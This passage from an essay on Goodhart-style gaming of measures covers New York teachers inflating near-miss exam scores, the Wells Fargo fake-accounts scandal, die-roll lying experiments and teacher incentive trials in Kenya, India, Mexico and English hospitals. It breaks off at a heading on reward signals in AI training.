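Dee and colleagues estimate that the extra points raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10. After the reform, most pupils who narrowly failed retook the exam, and some scored much higher. Pupils whose teachers had given them a passing score never had to learn the material properly, which hurt those who might have earned the advanced diploma.

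If pressure on schools had been the motive, teachers should have raised more scores where the pressure was greater. Dee and colleagues tested this in several ways and found nothing of the kind:

| Comparison | Near misses raised |
|---|---|
| Before federal and city accountability (2001–02) | 60.0% |
| After both had begun (2008–10) | 42.4% |
| Schools that missed their federal goals | 44.1% |
| Schools that met them | 43.8% |
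| Schools with a D or F from the city | 43.4% |
| Schools with an A or B | 42.1% |
| Schools where staff could earn a bonus | 41.3% |
| Schools without the bonus | 44.2% |

The bonus comparison is the strongest because it comes from a randomised experiment. The experiment offered schools bonuses of up to $3,000 per union member, based partly on exam results.

Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers acted mostly out of "altruism", to spare pupils the consequences of barely failing. They reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other motives, and they acknowledge that a more specific cause may yet be found. Still, some evidence supports it directly. Teachers were less likely to raise the scores of pupils who behaved badly or were often absent. They also raised scores on optional exams in subjects such as physics, which pupils did not need to graduate. Local habit also played a part,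 since a department's practice tended to persist where the same teachers stayed.

This is a problem for the idea that people game a measure when their own jobs or pay depend on it. It is less of a problem for the idea that stakes matter, because the exams had always been important to the pupils. Teachers raised scores to 65 because 65 had consequences, and they raised fewer scores to 55 as the state phased out the diploma that depended on it. Cheating also rose in Chicago, where the promotion rule threatened pupils more than teachers. Removing the penalties for teachers would therefore not be enough to prevent cheating if they still mark the papers of children they want to help.

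## The Wells Fargo fake-accounts scandal

Unlike the New York teachers, who added points to help their pupils, branch staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, gamed their sales figures at their customers' expense. Between 2002 and 2016 they opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and other products, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, whose facts the bank accepted as true in 2020. They also sold many products that they knew customers did not need.

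The most detailed account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors published after their lawyers interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The bank tracked both gaming and the quality of new accounts for many years while its sales goals rose, so its records allow a partial test of what made the gaming worse.

### Scorecards, rankings and the January campaign

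Cross-selling means selling more products to existing customers, such as a savings account or credit card to someone with a checking account. Wells Fargo regularly published its average number of products per household and told investors that growth in this number showed its strategy was working. The number was meant to measure how well the bank met its customers' needs, but it could be gamed because an unused account counted as much as one that a family used every day.

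Carrie Tolstedt ran the branches from 2002 and the whole retail division, the Community Bank, from 2007. She and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, were responsible for the yearly sales goals. People at the bank called these "50/50 plans", because leadership expected only half the regions to meet them. Regions passed the goals down to branches, and a scorecard, updated daily, showed employees and managers how they were doing. Other daily and monthly reports ranked managers against one another. In 2007 Shelley Freeman, who ran the Los Angeles region, noted that her staff had reached 99% of their product goal and wrote, "I hate numbers that start with 9!"

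Each year from 2003 the bank ran a campaign called Jump into January, with higher daily targets. Bankers listed friends and relatives as prospects, and many held back accounts from December so they would count in January. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed a gauntlet and made each manager run down it to a whiteboard and report the number of sales. Pressure to find customers continued all year. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

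Pay depended partly on these figures. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 for the quarter. The bonus rose to $500 at about 11 sales a day and $800 at 13. After 2010 the bank also tied job ratings to the sales goals, so an employee who missed a goal could get a bad review as well as lose the bonus.

In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought charges against five former Wells Fargo executives. Its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* alleges that the bank dismissed about 8,520 people for poor sales performance between 2011 and the third quarter of 2016. In one example, a branch manager received a formal warning after her branch reached 98% of its goal in one quarter and 90% in the next.

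### How junk accounts raised the next goal

The bank set each year's goal by adding growth to the previous year's sales. In 2002, when one executive proposed an increase of 4%, Tolstedt asked for between 10% and 15%. The previous year's sales included accounts that staff called "junk", and according to the Department of Justice agreement, the leadership rarely took this into account.

Suppose a branch can sell 1,000 products a year that customers want, and the bank asks for 10% more than it sold the year before. If staff make up every shortfall with junk, the goals develop like this:

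| Year | Goal | Products customers want | Junk products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,210 | 1,000 | 210 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 1,000 | 331 |
| 4 | 1,464 | 1,000 | 464 |

By the fourth year almost a third of sales are junk, although demand has not changed and the bank has asked for the same growth each time. If the bank had left junk sales out of the calculation, the goal would have stayed at 1,100.

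Soviet managers responded to their ratchet by holding back output to keep their next target low. Individual bankers probably had much less reason to do this. One person's sales made little difference to the region's total, and at least 30% of Community Bank staff left in every twelve-month period between 2011 and 2015, so many would be gone before the next goal took effect.

The fake accounts barely changed the figure that investors saw, the average number of products per household. The bank generally closed an unfunded account within 60 to 90 days, so it helped a banker meet a sales goal but soon dropped out of the average. FTI Consulting, a firm working for the directors' lawyers, recalculated the average without the unfunded accounts. The largest change in any quarter was 0.02, for example from 6.16 to 6.14 at the end of 2013. When the firm also removed suspected fake-funded accounts and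 unauthorised credit cards, the average changed by at most 0.04.

These figures understate how much of the published average was worthless. Debit cards were its largest category, and an unused card could stay in the average for up to four years. FTI did not remove those cards. The Department of Justice agreement, which accounts for unused products, describes the inflation as substantial.

The published average also made it harder for executives to lower the goals. In October 2012 the division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, wondered why Tolstedt was preparing a plan they knew was unattainable. A colleague answered that Tolstedt was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". Goodhart similarly argued that authorities with a target have their own stake in appearing to meet it.

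Executives also had a commercial reason to tolerate low-quality accounts. Raphaelson reportedly thought it acceptable to sell ten such accounts to get one good one. He and Tolstedt feared that stricter rules would reduce sales of accounts that customers used as well.

### How staff gamed the quality check

After an increase in violations in 2002, the bank began to track its funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. If the share of empty accounts rises, staff are probably selling more accounts that customers don't want. A single empty account does not prove misconduct, since people sometimes open an account and never use it.

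The funding rate was useful as an audit measure while little depended on it. In 2010 the bank began using it to set district managers' bonuses, and a manager whose rate fell below 85% could lose part of the bonus. By the end of 2013 it was also part of ordinary bankers' bonus plans. Individual sales had a funding requirement too. According to one investigation file, a banker got credit for a new account only once it had $100 in it.

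Some staff therefore supplied the $100 themselves. Others opened a second account in a customer's name, moved $100 into it from the first and then moved the money back, which the bank called "simulated funding". In 2015 the bank hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to look for this pattern. The firm identified 1,534,280 accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 that staff might have funded this way, though some of the transfers may have been genuine. The number of suspect accounts peaked in early 2012, reached a slightly lower peak in the third quarter of 2013 and then fell steadily.

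Managers also found that they could legally treat the quality standard as an allowance for junk accounts. The standard required a funding rate of 87.5%, so a branch that opened 1,000 accounts could leave 125 of them empty and still meet it. Pam Conboy, who ran the Arizona region, told a district manager to keep branches above the required rate but warned of the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100%. Conboy took Arizona from last place to first in the sales rankings within two years, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study her methods.

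Staff also gamed the customer surveys. The bank phoned customers to ask about the service, and staff who feared a poor score entered false phone numbers or replaced the customer's email address with their own. At one branch, the manager and her staff deleted at least 192 phone numbers.

The funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. Because of simulated funding, the true rate at the low point was probably lower than reported. The later recovery was probably mostly real, even though bankers' bonuses depended on the rate by then, because suspected simulated funding was falling while the rate rose. FTI removed the suspect accounts from the Los Angeles figures and found the same trends, but the directors describe no such check for the whole bank.

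### What the bank knew, and when

The number of recorded gaming cases had begun to rise long before the scandal became public:

| Period | Gaming cases or allegations | Staff who left because of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 63 in the year | 21 |
| 2004 (projected) | 680 in the year | 223 |
| Second quarter of 2007 | 288 in the quarter | 61 |
| Fourth quarter of 2013 | 1,469 in the quarter | 447 |
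| First quarter of 2016 | 958 in the quarter | 162 |

The yearly and quarterly figures come from different sources within the bank and are not strictly comparable. The later ones count allegations, some of which investigators did not confirm, and the departures include resignations. The workforce also changed greatly after the bank merged with a rival, Wachovia, at the start of 2009. Even so, allegations per employee nearly tripled between 2007 and 2013, and departures per employee roughly quadrupled.

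In August 2004 a manager in the bank's investigations unit reported that staff felt they could not meet the goals without gaming, and that they cheated because they feared losing their jobs. Two similar banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their sales incentives. The manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or eliminating the goals and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them. The bank's chief auditor and a senior lawyer received the report, but a memorandum sent to Tolstedt that December left out what it said.

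The bank mostly responded with training and dismissals. In 2012 another internal team blamed the job ratings, and its leader recommended that the bank stop raising sales goals. The bank lowered the goals slightly for 2013. In October and December 2013, the *Los Angeles Times* published articles about the pressure and the fake accounts. Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015, and the bank settled with the city and two federal regulators in September 2016.

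### Why firing 1% of staff looked like good news

After the first newspaper article, John Stumpf, the chief executive, asked how many people the bank was firing for sales violations. The answer was about 1,000 a year, or 1% of the Community Bank's workforce. Stumpf took this to mean that 99% of staff were doing their jobs properly. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low, and thought it suggested that the bank's employees were more ethical than the general population.

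They treated the share of staff the bank caught as the share who cheated. They also overlooked that the bank was dismissing different people each year. Dismissing 1% of a workforce of 100,000 each year for five years adds up to 5,000 people, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 between January 2011 and March 2016.

The chance of getting caught seems to have been very low. The OCC alleges that until about 2012 the bank found violations only if a customer or colleague reported them. It then began to search its data for suspicious activity, but investigated only the most extreme cases. In 2013, one of its thresholds for simulated funding was 50 suspicious accounts within five months. From July 2014 about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding, and the monitoring team referred an average of three of them for investigation. Such signs do not prove misconduct, but with thresholds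 this high, one can infer almost nothing from the number of dismissals about how many people were cheating.

By contrast, a manager could see from the daily scorecard who was missing a sales goal. The head of investigations testified that a boss was almost certain to know about a missed goal, while a banker who opened an unauthorised account had very little chance of getting caught. Unlike the teacher in the earlier example, who faced no penalty for leaving answers unaltered, an honest banker who missed the goal also risked losing the job. By the OCC's figures, the bank dismissed more people for poor sales than for sales violations.

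Stumpf also misread the dismissals. In May 2015 he wrote to a colleague that about two-thirds of them were for "gaming the monitoring of the system", for example by changing phone numbers, and offered this as evidence that staff were not forcing products on customers. But the surveys that these staff blocked were one way the bank could have learned about unwanted products.

### Pressure or bonuses?

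The directors concluded that pressure to meet the goals did more to cause misconduct than bonuses did. Their lawyers read 1,341 investigation files on people who had left because of sales violations. These employees often mentioned pressure from their managers but seldom mentioned bonuses.

The files are imperfect evidence for this. The lawyers did not choose them at random, and deliberately included a large share of managers. As Wells Fargo's directors acknowledge, someone who has admitted to fraud also has a good reason to blame pressure from a boss rather than a desire for money. Laboratory experiments that vary how much a lie pays better isolate the effect of money.

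Still, the 2004 investigators had come to the same conclusion, and the sums involved make it plausible. Moving up from nine sales a day to 11 was worth an extra $250 a quarter, much less than most people would lose if they lost their job, so the stakes could be high even with small bonuses or none.

Middle managers also passed on the pressure. Branch managers seldom said they had been ordered to cheat, but their subordinates often said that branch managers had encouraged or directed misconduct. One employee said that a manager would point out late in the day how many accounts the branch still needed, and that everyone understood what this implied. Staff who moved between branches took the methods with them. One East Coast manager had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as if they came automatically with an account.

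### What made it worse

Wells Fargo had sales goals long before the worst years, and gaming was already a known problem in 2002. That summer, investigators found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had been gaming a promotion, mostly with false referrals but also with debit cards that customers had not requested. A single rise in the stakes therefore can't explain why the gaming began, though it may help explain why it grew.

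The stakes rose after 2010, when job ratings began to depend on the sales goals. But staff already feared for their jobs in 2004, so the new ratings may partly have formalised what managers were doing anyway. The funding rate had also been falling since 2005.

The goals became harder to meet over a longer period, as the bank raised them every year from 2002 to 2012 while many customers already had the products it wanted to sell. According to the Department of Justice agreement, the most serious deterioration dates to 2010, when the plans "diverged further from market opportunity" because of changing demand, the state of the economy and new regulations. The new ratings arrived at about the same time, so the figures for the whole bank can't be used to separate the effect of harder goals from that of higher stakes.

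The January campaign allows a better comparison, because the same branches had higher targets in that month than in the others. According to the OCC, the January goal could be as high as 12% of the yearly total, compared with about 8% for an even share. In every year from 2008, the funding rate in January was below the monthly average. The accounts that bankers had held back from December should have raised the January rate if customers really wanted them. Harder targets are not the only possible cause, since January also brought extra rewards and attention, and customers may have less money to deposit after Christmas. But slow changes in the bank's culture or staffing would not easily explain the pattern.

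Some of the rise in recorded cases probably came from the bank looking harder for them. In 2002 it responded to an increase in violations with a task force, which introduced measures including audits to find suspicious activity, and about a decade later it started its data monitoring. Allegations peaked in the same quarter as the newspaper articles, which probably encouraged more people to report what they had seen. The bank then paused its monitoring from December 2013 until about July 2014 because executives were worried about the number of dismissals. Part of the fall in allegations after the peak may be due only to this pause.

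The funding rate is better evidence because it does not depend on employees reporting their colleagues. It fell as allegations rose and recovered as they declined, so the change in misconduct was probably real. The merger brought in unfamiliar branches and the financial crisis left customers with less money, so both could also have lowered the rate for a time. But if the decline was as steady as Wells Fargo's directors describe, the rate was already falling before 2008, which neither event can explain.

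The recovery is harder to interpret because the bank made several changes at once. It lowered its sales goals for 2013 and 2014, though not to a level the directors considered achievable. It also gave account quality more weight in bonuses and moved towards judging staff on more than their numbers. Two witnesses recalled an instruction from around 2013 or 2014 not to fire people for missing sales goals, but the OCC alleges that the bank issued no such guidance until after it abolished the goals.

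The directors argue that only abolishing the goals could solve the problem. The funding rate does not fully support this, because much of its recovery came while the goals were still in force. Easier goals and closer checking may have helped a great deal. But the rate did not cover products such as debit cards, and 960 people still left because of sales violations in 2015.

### Did the directors spare themselves?

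The 2017 report placed most of the blame on Tolstedt, who declined an interview on her lawyers' advice, and on Stumpf. It criticised the board for centralising risk management too late, accepting vague assurances from executives, and not pressing Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. The directors said that executives had misled them. In May 2015, for instance, a presentation to the board's risk committee mentioned 230 dismissals, although the bank's investigators had counted 1,229 departures for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014.

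Critics thought the board was judging itself. The four directors who led the investigation included the board's chair and, as the California State Assembly noted, the head of its risk committee. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called the report independent only in name and pointed out that it appeared two weeks before a shareholders' meeting where all four faced a vote. *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017) was similarly critical.

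Shearman & Sterling, the law firm that did most of the work on the report, had its own conflict of interest. American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* revealed that the firm was also defending the directors in a shareholder lawsuit over the same scandal. Lawyers for David Julian, the bank's former chief auditor, raised the conflict in court. The conflict was real, although Julian was fighting the OCC's charges and had an interest in discrediting the report.

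Buerkle argued in *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself* that the directors had missed earlier warning signs, and the board's report contains evidence for this. Papers for the board's audit committee had mentioned sales gaming since at least 2002, although they did not mark it as an important risk. The directors say they first learned of the 5,300 dismissals in September 2016, but in May of that year the audit committee had received figures showing 2,287 departures over sales violations in 2014 and 2015 alone.

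These conflicts make the report less reliable on what the board knew than on what happened in the branches. The bank later accepted the main facts about the sales goals in its settlement with the Justice Department, and several former executives, including Julian, confirmed them under oath.

### The end of the sales goals

Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals on 1 October 2016, less than a month after agreeing to pay $185 million to Los Angeles and the two federal regulators. It made base pay a larger share of branch employees' earnings and tied bonuses to customer service and long-term relationships. It also began to email customers shortly after anyone opened an account in their name. The emails can help customers catch a fake account, but only if the address on file is theirs. According to the Department of Justice agreement, millions of accounts had false contact details.

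Stumpf resigned that October and lost about $69 million in pay, and Tolstedt lost about $66 million. In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations (FDIC OIG, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, 2020). OCC (2023) reported that Tolstedt had accepted a $17 million penalty and a ban from the banking industry. According to OCC (2025), eight former executives had by then paid $43,175,000 in total, and the regulator had ruled against three more: Russ Anderson, Julian and another senior auditor. Almost all the employees who had lost their jobs over sales violations worked in the branches.

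The longest-lasting penalty came from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which in 2018 barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. To get the limit removed, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and have outsiders review the changes. The Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the bank had met these conditions. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reported that the bank had no public consent orders left, but National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* counted one other public enforcement action still in force.

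## Experiments and reforms that raised stakes on purpose

Ryazan, Atlanta and Wells Fargo became famous because people there gamed a measure, so they can't show how often high stakes lead to gaming. Suppose 1,000 organisations attach large rewards to a measure, staff at 50 of them seriously game it, and journalists expose ten. In every case the public hears about, serious gaming followed high stakes, yet it happened in only 5% of the organisations. A fairer test uses cases that researchers chose because the stakes varied, regardless of whether anyone gamed the measure. The Brazilian exam study did this, as did studies in laboratories, schools and hospitals.

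### Lying about a die roll

In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid according to the report. Larger payments seem to make little difference to how much people lie. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, who introduced the task, tripled the payments and found no significant change in lying. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond later combined many such studies and saw almost no increase in the average report even when the stakes rose 500-fold, though that result relied heavily on the experiments in Kajackaite and Gneezy's *Incentives and cheating* (2017).

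Kajackaite and Gneezy paid students in San Diego $1, $5, $20 or $50 if they reported rolling a five on a die, and nothing otherwise. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but honest students would report a five about 17% of the time. If 25% report one, about 10% of those who rolled something else must have lied.

Some students may have doubted that the roll was really private, and a payment of $50 could have made them more suspicious. Kajackaite and Gneezy therefore ran a second version, the "mind game", in which students first thought of a number and kept it to themselves. They then rolled the die and said whether it matched. Even a hidden camera could not have exposed a lie. There were 75 students at each payment in each game:

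| Payment | Reported a five | Estimated share of losers who lied | Reported a match in the mind game | Estimated share of losers who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 10% | 32% | 18% |
| $5 | 29% | 15% | 47% | 36% |
| $20 | 33% | 20% | 41% | 29% |
| $50 | 23% | 8% | 49% | 39% |

The differences between payments in the ordinary game could easily be due to chance, but lying rose significantly with the payment in the mind game. It also rose significantly in a variant where a lie took the money away from another student, with 28% reporting a match for $1 and 49% for $50.

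Kajackaite and Gneezy explain this by adding fear of exposure to a person's discomfort with lying itself, and they assume that the fear grows faster than the payment. Suppose someone with no fear of exposure would lie for any payment over $3, and fear raises that threshold by the square of the payment divided by 50, in dollars. The fear adds 2 cents at a payment of $1, 50 cents at $5, $8 at $20 and $50 at $50. With the fear, this person would lie for $5 or $20, but not for $1 or $50.

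If this is right, the flat results in the ordinary die-roll task don't mean that people ignore the stakes. A bigger payment gives them more reason to lie but also more reason to worry. But the drop at $50 is small enough that it could be due to chance, and secrecy doesn't always lead to lying. Kajackaite and Gneezy mention an experiment in which Germans tossed coins at home and reported the results by telephone. Very few people seem to have cheated, even though nobody could check. In the mind game, too, most of the students who failed to match their number admitted it, even when a match paid $50.

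The result also held outside universities. In *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026), people from a broader British online sample lied about as much, on average, when more money was at stake. But an average can hide changes in opposite directions. Hilbig and Thielmann had each participant report many rolls at different payments, some above €100, to see how each person reacted. Some people cheated more as the payment rose, and others cheated less. A third group cheated for almost any sum, and a fourth never cheated. An employer that raises its bonuses could therefore see the same average dishonesty, but from different people.

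Lying does tend to rise with the payment when the rules present lying as a choice. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined 565 experiments on dishonesty. Larger payments increased lying in games where one player sends another a true or false message, but not in private reports such as the die roll. Kajackaite and Gneezy also cite an experiment in which participants played chief executives reporting their company's earnings and were told that a false report was legal. Lying rose from 18% to 79% as it became more profitable.

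This matters because much gaming is legal. A teacher who drills pupils on likely exam questions has less to fear from exposure than one who alters answer sheets, so we should expect coaching to respond more to the stakes than the die-roll results suggest.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya. Researchers had picked the schools at random from 100 that the education ministry considered in particular need of help. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared these schools with the other 50 during the two years of prizes and for one year afterwards.

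The prizes depended on either a school's average score in the district exams or its improvement over earlier results. They ranged from bed linen worth $26 to a suit worth $51, or 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary. Twenty-four of the 50 schools won a prize, so most teachers had a realistic chance.

To discourage schools from losing weak pupils to raise their average, the charity counted every pupil enrolled at the start and gave very low marks to anyone who missed the exam. On multiple-choice papers, an absent pupil got 15 out of 100, while guessing would have earned about 25. The charity hoped that teachers would try harder to keep children in school.

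The teachers found an easier way to raise the average, which was to get more pupils to take the exam. Suppose 60 of a school's 100 pupils take a paper and score 38 on average, while the 40 absent pupils are each given a score of 15. The school's average is 28.8. If seven of the absent pupils turn up and score 25 by guessing every answer, the average rises to 29.5, although nobody has learned anything. In the second year, the share of pupils taking the exam was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools, but the dropout rate was no lower. Glewwe and colleagues calculate that higher attendance at the exam accounted for about two-thirds of the gain on the prize formula.

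These are the estimated effects in standard deviations:

| Result | First year | Second year | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize formula | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| District exam, which counted | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Charity's own exam, which did not | 0.05 | −0.02 | not available |

The charity's exam was an audit measure, and by the second year it showed no gain. Teachers in the prize schools were no more likely to be at work or to set homework than teachers in the other schools, but they held more exam preparation sessions. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils' reports showed no difference in homework between the prize schools and the others.

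The second-year gap between the two exams could be due to chance, which weakens the evidence of score inflation. The charity's exam also changed that year from multiple-choice questions to mostly written answers, so some of the gap may reflect pupils' new skill at multiple choice, though that would still be a narrow gain. The gains disappeared after the prizes ended, but this is not strong evidence of inflation either, because the effects of almost all education programmes fade when the programmes stop.

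### Bonuses for teachers in India

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reported a much better result from 300 rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. At 100 of the schools, chosen at random, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress. At another 100, all the teachers shared a bonus for the whole school's progress. The last 100 had no bonuses.

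In the first year, teachers received 500 rupees for every percentage point beyond the first five that the average score in maths and language rose. A 12-point rise was therefore worth 3,500 rupees to a teacher, whose salary was typically about 8,000 a month. The average bonus was meant to be about 3% of a year's salary.

Several rules were meant to prevent gaming. Every pupil's progress counted equally, so teachers gained nothing by concentrating on children near a pass mark. A pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, and in the second year as having fallen back by five points. Few test questions appeared twice, and outside teams gave the tests, checked the pupils' identities and marked the papers at a central location the same day.

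The bonus also included a ratchet, because each year's final score became the starting point for the next. A teacher who held scores down by one point would lose 500 rupees that year and could gain only 500 the next, so there was no profit in holding back. If a class's scores fell, it kept its old starting point, so a bad year did not make the next one easier. Soviet directors did profit from holding back, because narrowly missing a harder plan would have lost them the whole bonus.

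After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, for which their teachers received no bonus. If teachers had moved time from these subjects to maths and language, science scores should have fallen. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no evidence that schools had kept weak pupils away from the tests or gamed them in any other way.

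Individual bonuses worked no better than group bonuses in the first year. After the second year, the effect was 0.28 standard deviations with individual bonuses and 0.15 with group ones, though the difference was only marginally significant. A teacher's work has more influence on an individual bonus than on a group one, so the stronger incentive seems to have produced more learning.

These teachers had a lot of room to improve without gaming the test. A national survey had found that a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. The bonuses did not improve attendance, but teachers worked harder when they were there. Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that rewards are more likely to do good where people make little effort and where preparing for the test is close to ordinary good teaching. Both conditions probably held in Andhra Pradesh.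 They also mention two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, in which bonuses for teachers had no effect on learning.

### Paying pupils in Mexico

Behrman, Parker and Todd (2015), in *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers*, describe a trial at 88 Mexican high schools with over 40,000 pupils. The researchers randomly assigned the schools to four groups. In the first, only pupils could earn money for their results in curriculum-based maths tests. In the second, only teachers could earn it. In the third, pupils, teachers and administrators all could, and the fourth was a comparison group. Scores rose most when everyone could earn money and less when only pupils could. Paying only the teachers had no effect.

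Part of the gain came from cheating. Martinelli, Parker and colleagues studied the same programme and found cheating in most classrooms, but significantly more where pupils could earn money, according to the American Economic Association. Because the researchers had assigned the payments at random, this is unusually direct evidence that higher stakes cause cheating. Jacob and Levitt's evidence from Chicago was less direct because the new rules there applied to the whole city at once.

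The Mexican trial also shows that cheating and learning can increase together. Pupils who want the money can study harder, copy from a neighbour or do both, and we can't tell from a higher average score how much of each they did. Outside markers would not notice copying unless they compared the pupils' answers.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

From about 2000, the British government limited how long patients in England could wait for hospital treatment. It also published star ratings of hospitals, and managers of poorly performing hospitals faced strong sanctions. People called the system "targets and terror". According to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from Britain's Office of Health Economics, the maximum wait for planned treatment fell from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. The target became steadily harder, as Soviet targets did, but it was the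 same for every hospital, so a hospital that did well one year didn't get a tougher target of its own the next.

Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt the system, so Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the two countries. They took the share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than 6, 9 or 12 months, and compared its change in England after 2001 with its change in Scotland. If the share had fallen by 20 percentage points in England and 5 in Scotland, for example, they would have attributed 15 points to the targets.

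They found that the targets had reduced long waits. Both published and unpublished figures showed a reduction, though its size differed. This makes it unlikely that hospitals met the targets only by improving the figures the public saw. There may still have been some gaming, and shorter waits don't necessarily mean better care.

Bevan and Hood (2006) are more critical in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. They compare the English system with the Soviet one, which also had early successes. They argue that the English system relied on the doubtful assumptions that the parts of health care with targets could stand for the whole, and that measurement errors and gaming would not matter much.

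Ambulance services across the United Kingdom were supposed to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compared the UK's countries, which all had this target, although it counted towards a star rating only in England. Reported response times improved far more in England, but in about a third of English ambulance services, staff had "corrected" recorded times to bring them under the limit.

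This comparison comes close to separating the effect of higher stakes from that of a harder target, which the records of Soviet factories and Wells Fargo could not do. The target stayed the same, and reported performance improved after the stakes rose, though staff had invented some of the improvement. The comparison can't show how much they invented, because an ambulance service can report the same number whether it drives faster or alters its records.

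Bevan and Hood argue more generally in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* that when a hospital reports that it has met a target, outsiders can't tell whether all is well. The hospital may have neglected something nobody measured, met the letter of the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or reported figures that hide a failure.

Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for harmful side effects of the target that no patient should wait more than four hours in an emergency department. They used data from all 155 hospital trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and the study found no evidence of any of the side effects that others had predicted.

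That is a strong result for the effects they tested, but a negative finding covers only what the data can show. A hospital could meet the target by moving a patient to another unit after three hours and 55 minutes. The recorded wait would be under four hours even if the patient was no closer to seeing a doctor. An unusual number of patients leaving just before the limit wouldn't prove this had happened, because staff who hurried to treat people approaching four hours would produce the same pattern. New York's exam scores were easier to interpret, since honest marking wouldn't produce a cluster at exactly 65.

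New Zealand had a six-hour limit for emergency departments, with weaker incentives than in England. Tenbensel and colleagues still found widespread gaming in at least four of its district health boards, so the size of the stakes can't be the only thing that determines how much people game.

### Conditions that limited gaming

Gaming was easiest where people recorded their own results. English ambulance staff could change a response time, but Indian teachers never handled the completed tests. New York's central marking is still the best evidence that who records the results affects gaming.

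But independent measurement didn't stop Kenyan teachers from raising their scores with little effort. They could coach pupils for a predictable exam and persuade more of them to take it, without altering any records. Preventing this requires rules about whom to count and what to test. The Kenyan charity did penalize absences from the exam, but this made it worthwhile to have pupils take it even if they only guessed. The Indian rules rewarded progress, so a pupil who turned up and learned nothing added little.

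The Indian and Kenyan trials differed in too many ways to show which rule caused their results to differ. Kenya's prizes went to the top schools, whereas any Indian school that improved enough earned money. Indian teachers may also have had more unused time. The trials do show that offering teachers money for test scores needn't produce much gaming, even over two years.

Target tension probably also mattered. An Indian teacher who raised scores by 8 points instead of 12 still earned a bonus, so no particular gain was worth cheating to reach. English hospitals had fixed limits but could meet them honestly by treating the patients who had waited longest, whereas Ryazan had no honest way to deliver 150,000 tons of meat. None of these studies randomly assigned easy and hard targets while keeping the reward the same, so the evidence that target tension matters comes mainly from comparing cases.

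All the good results call for caution, because responses to a reward can change over time. In Kenya, Glewwe and colleagues report that teachers took the prizes more seriously in the second year, once they had seen how the programme worked, and the gain on the prize formula grew from 0.13 to 0.22. The average gain in India also grew, from 0.15 to 0.22, but there it seems to have come from better teaching. People evidently need time to respond to a reward, honestly or not. Wells Fargo's staff had more than a decade to develop their methods and pass them on, so we can't infer from a clean two-year trial what would happen after ten years.

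The three school trials also offered rewards without threatening anybody's job, unlike the systems in Atlanta and at Wells Fargo. There is little laboratory evidence that penalties cause more gaming than rewards. In seven online experiments with 3,803 workers, people cheated about as much to avoid losing money as to gain it. The sums were small, though, and losing a job is far worse than missing a bonus worth 3% of a year's pay. The threat of dismissal may therefore be dangerous mainly because it raises the stakes so much. It also leaves honest employees without a safe option, as at Wells Fargo. English hospital managers faced serious penalties too, yet many patients did get treatment sooner.

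Trials also have a selection problem, but unlike scandals, they tend to understate gaming. Economists who knew about Chicago's cheating teachers designed the Indian bonuses to avoid the same problems, and their staff visited each school several times a year. Most employers that introduce a target have neither the expertise nor a reason to look so hard for gaming, especially when the results make them look successful.

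## Reward signals in AI training

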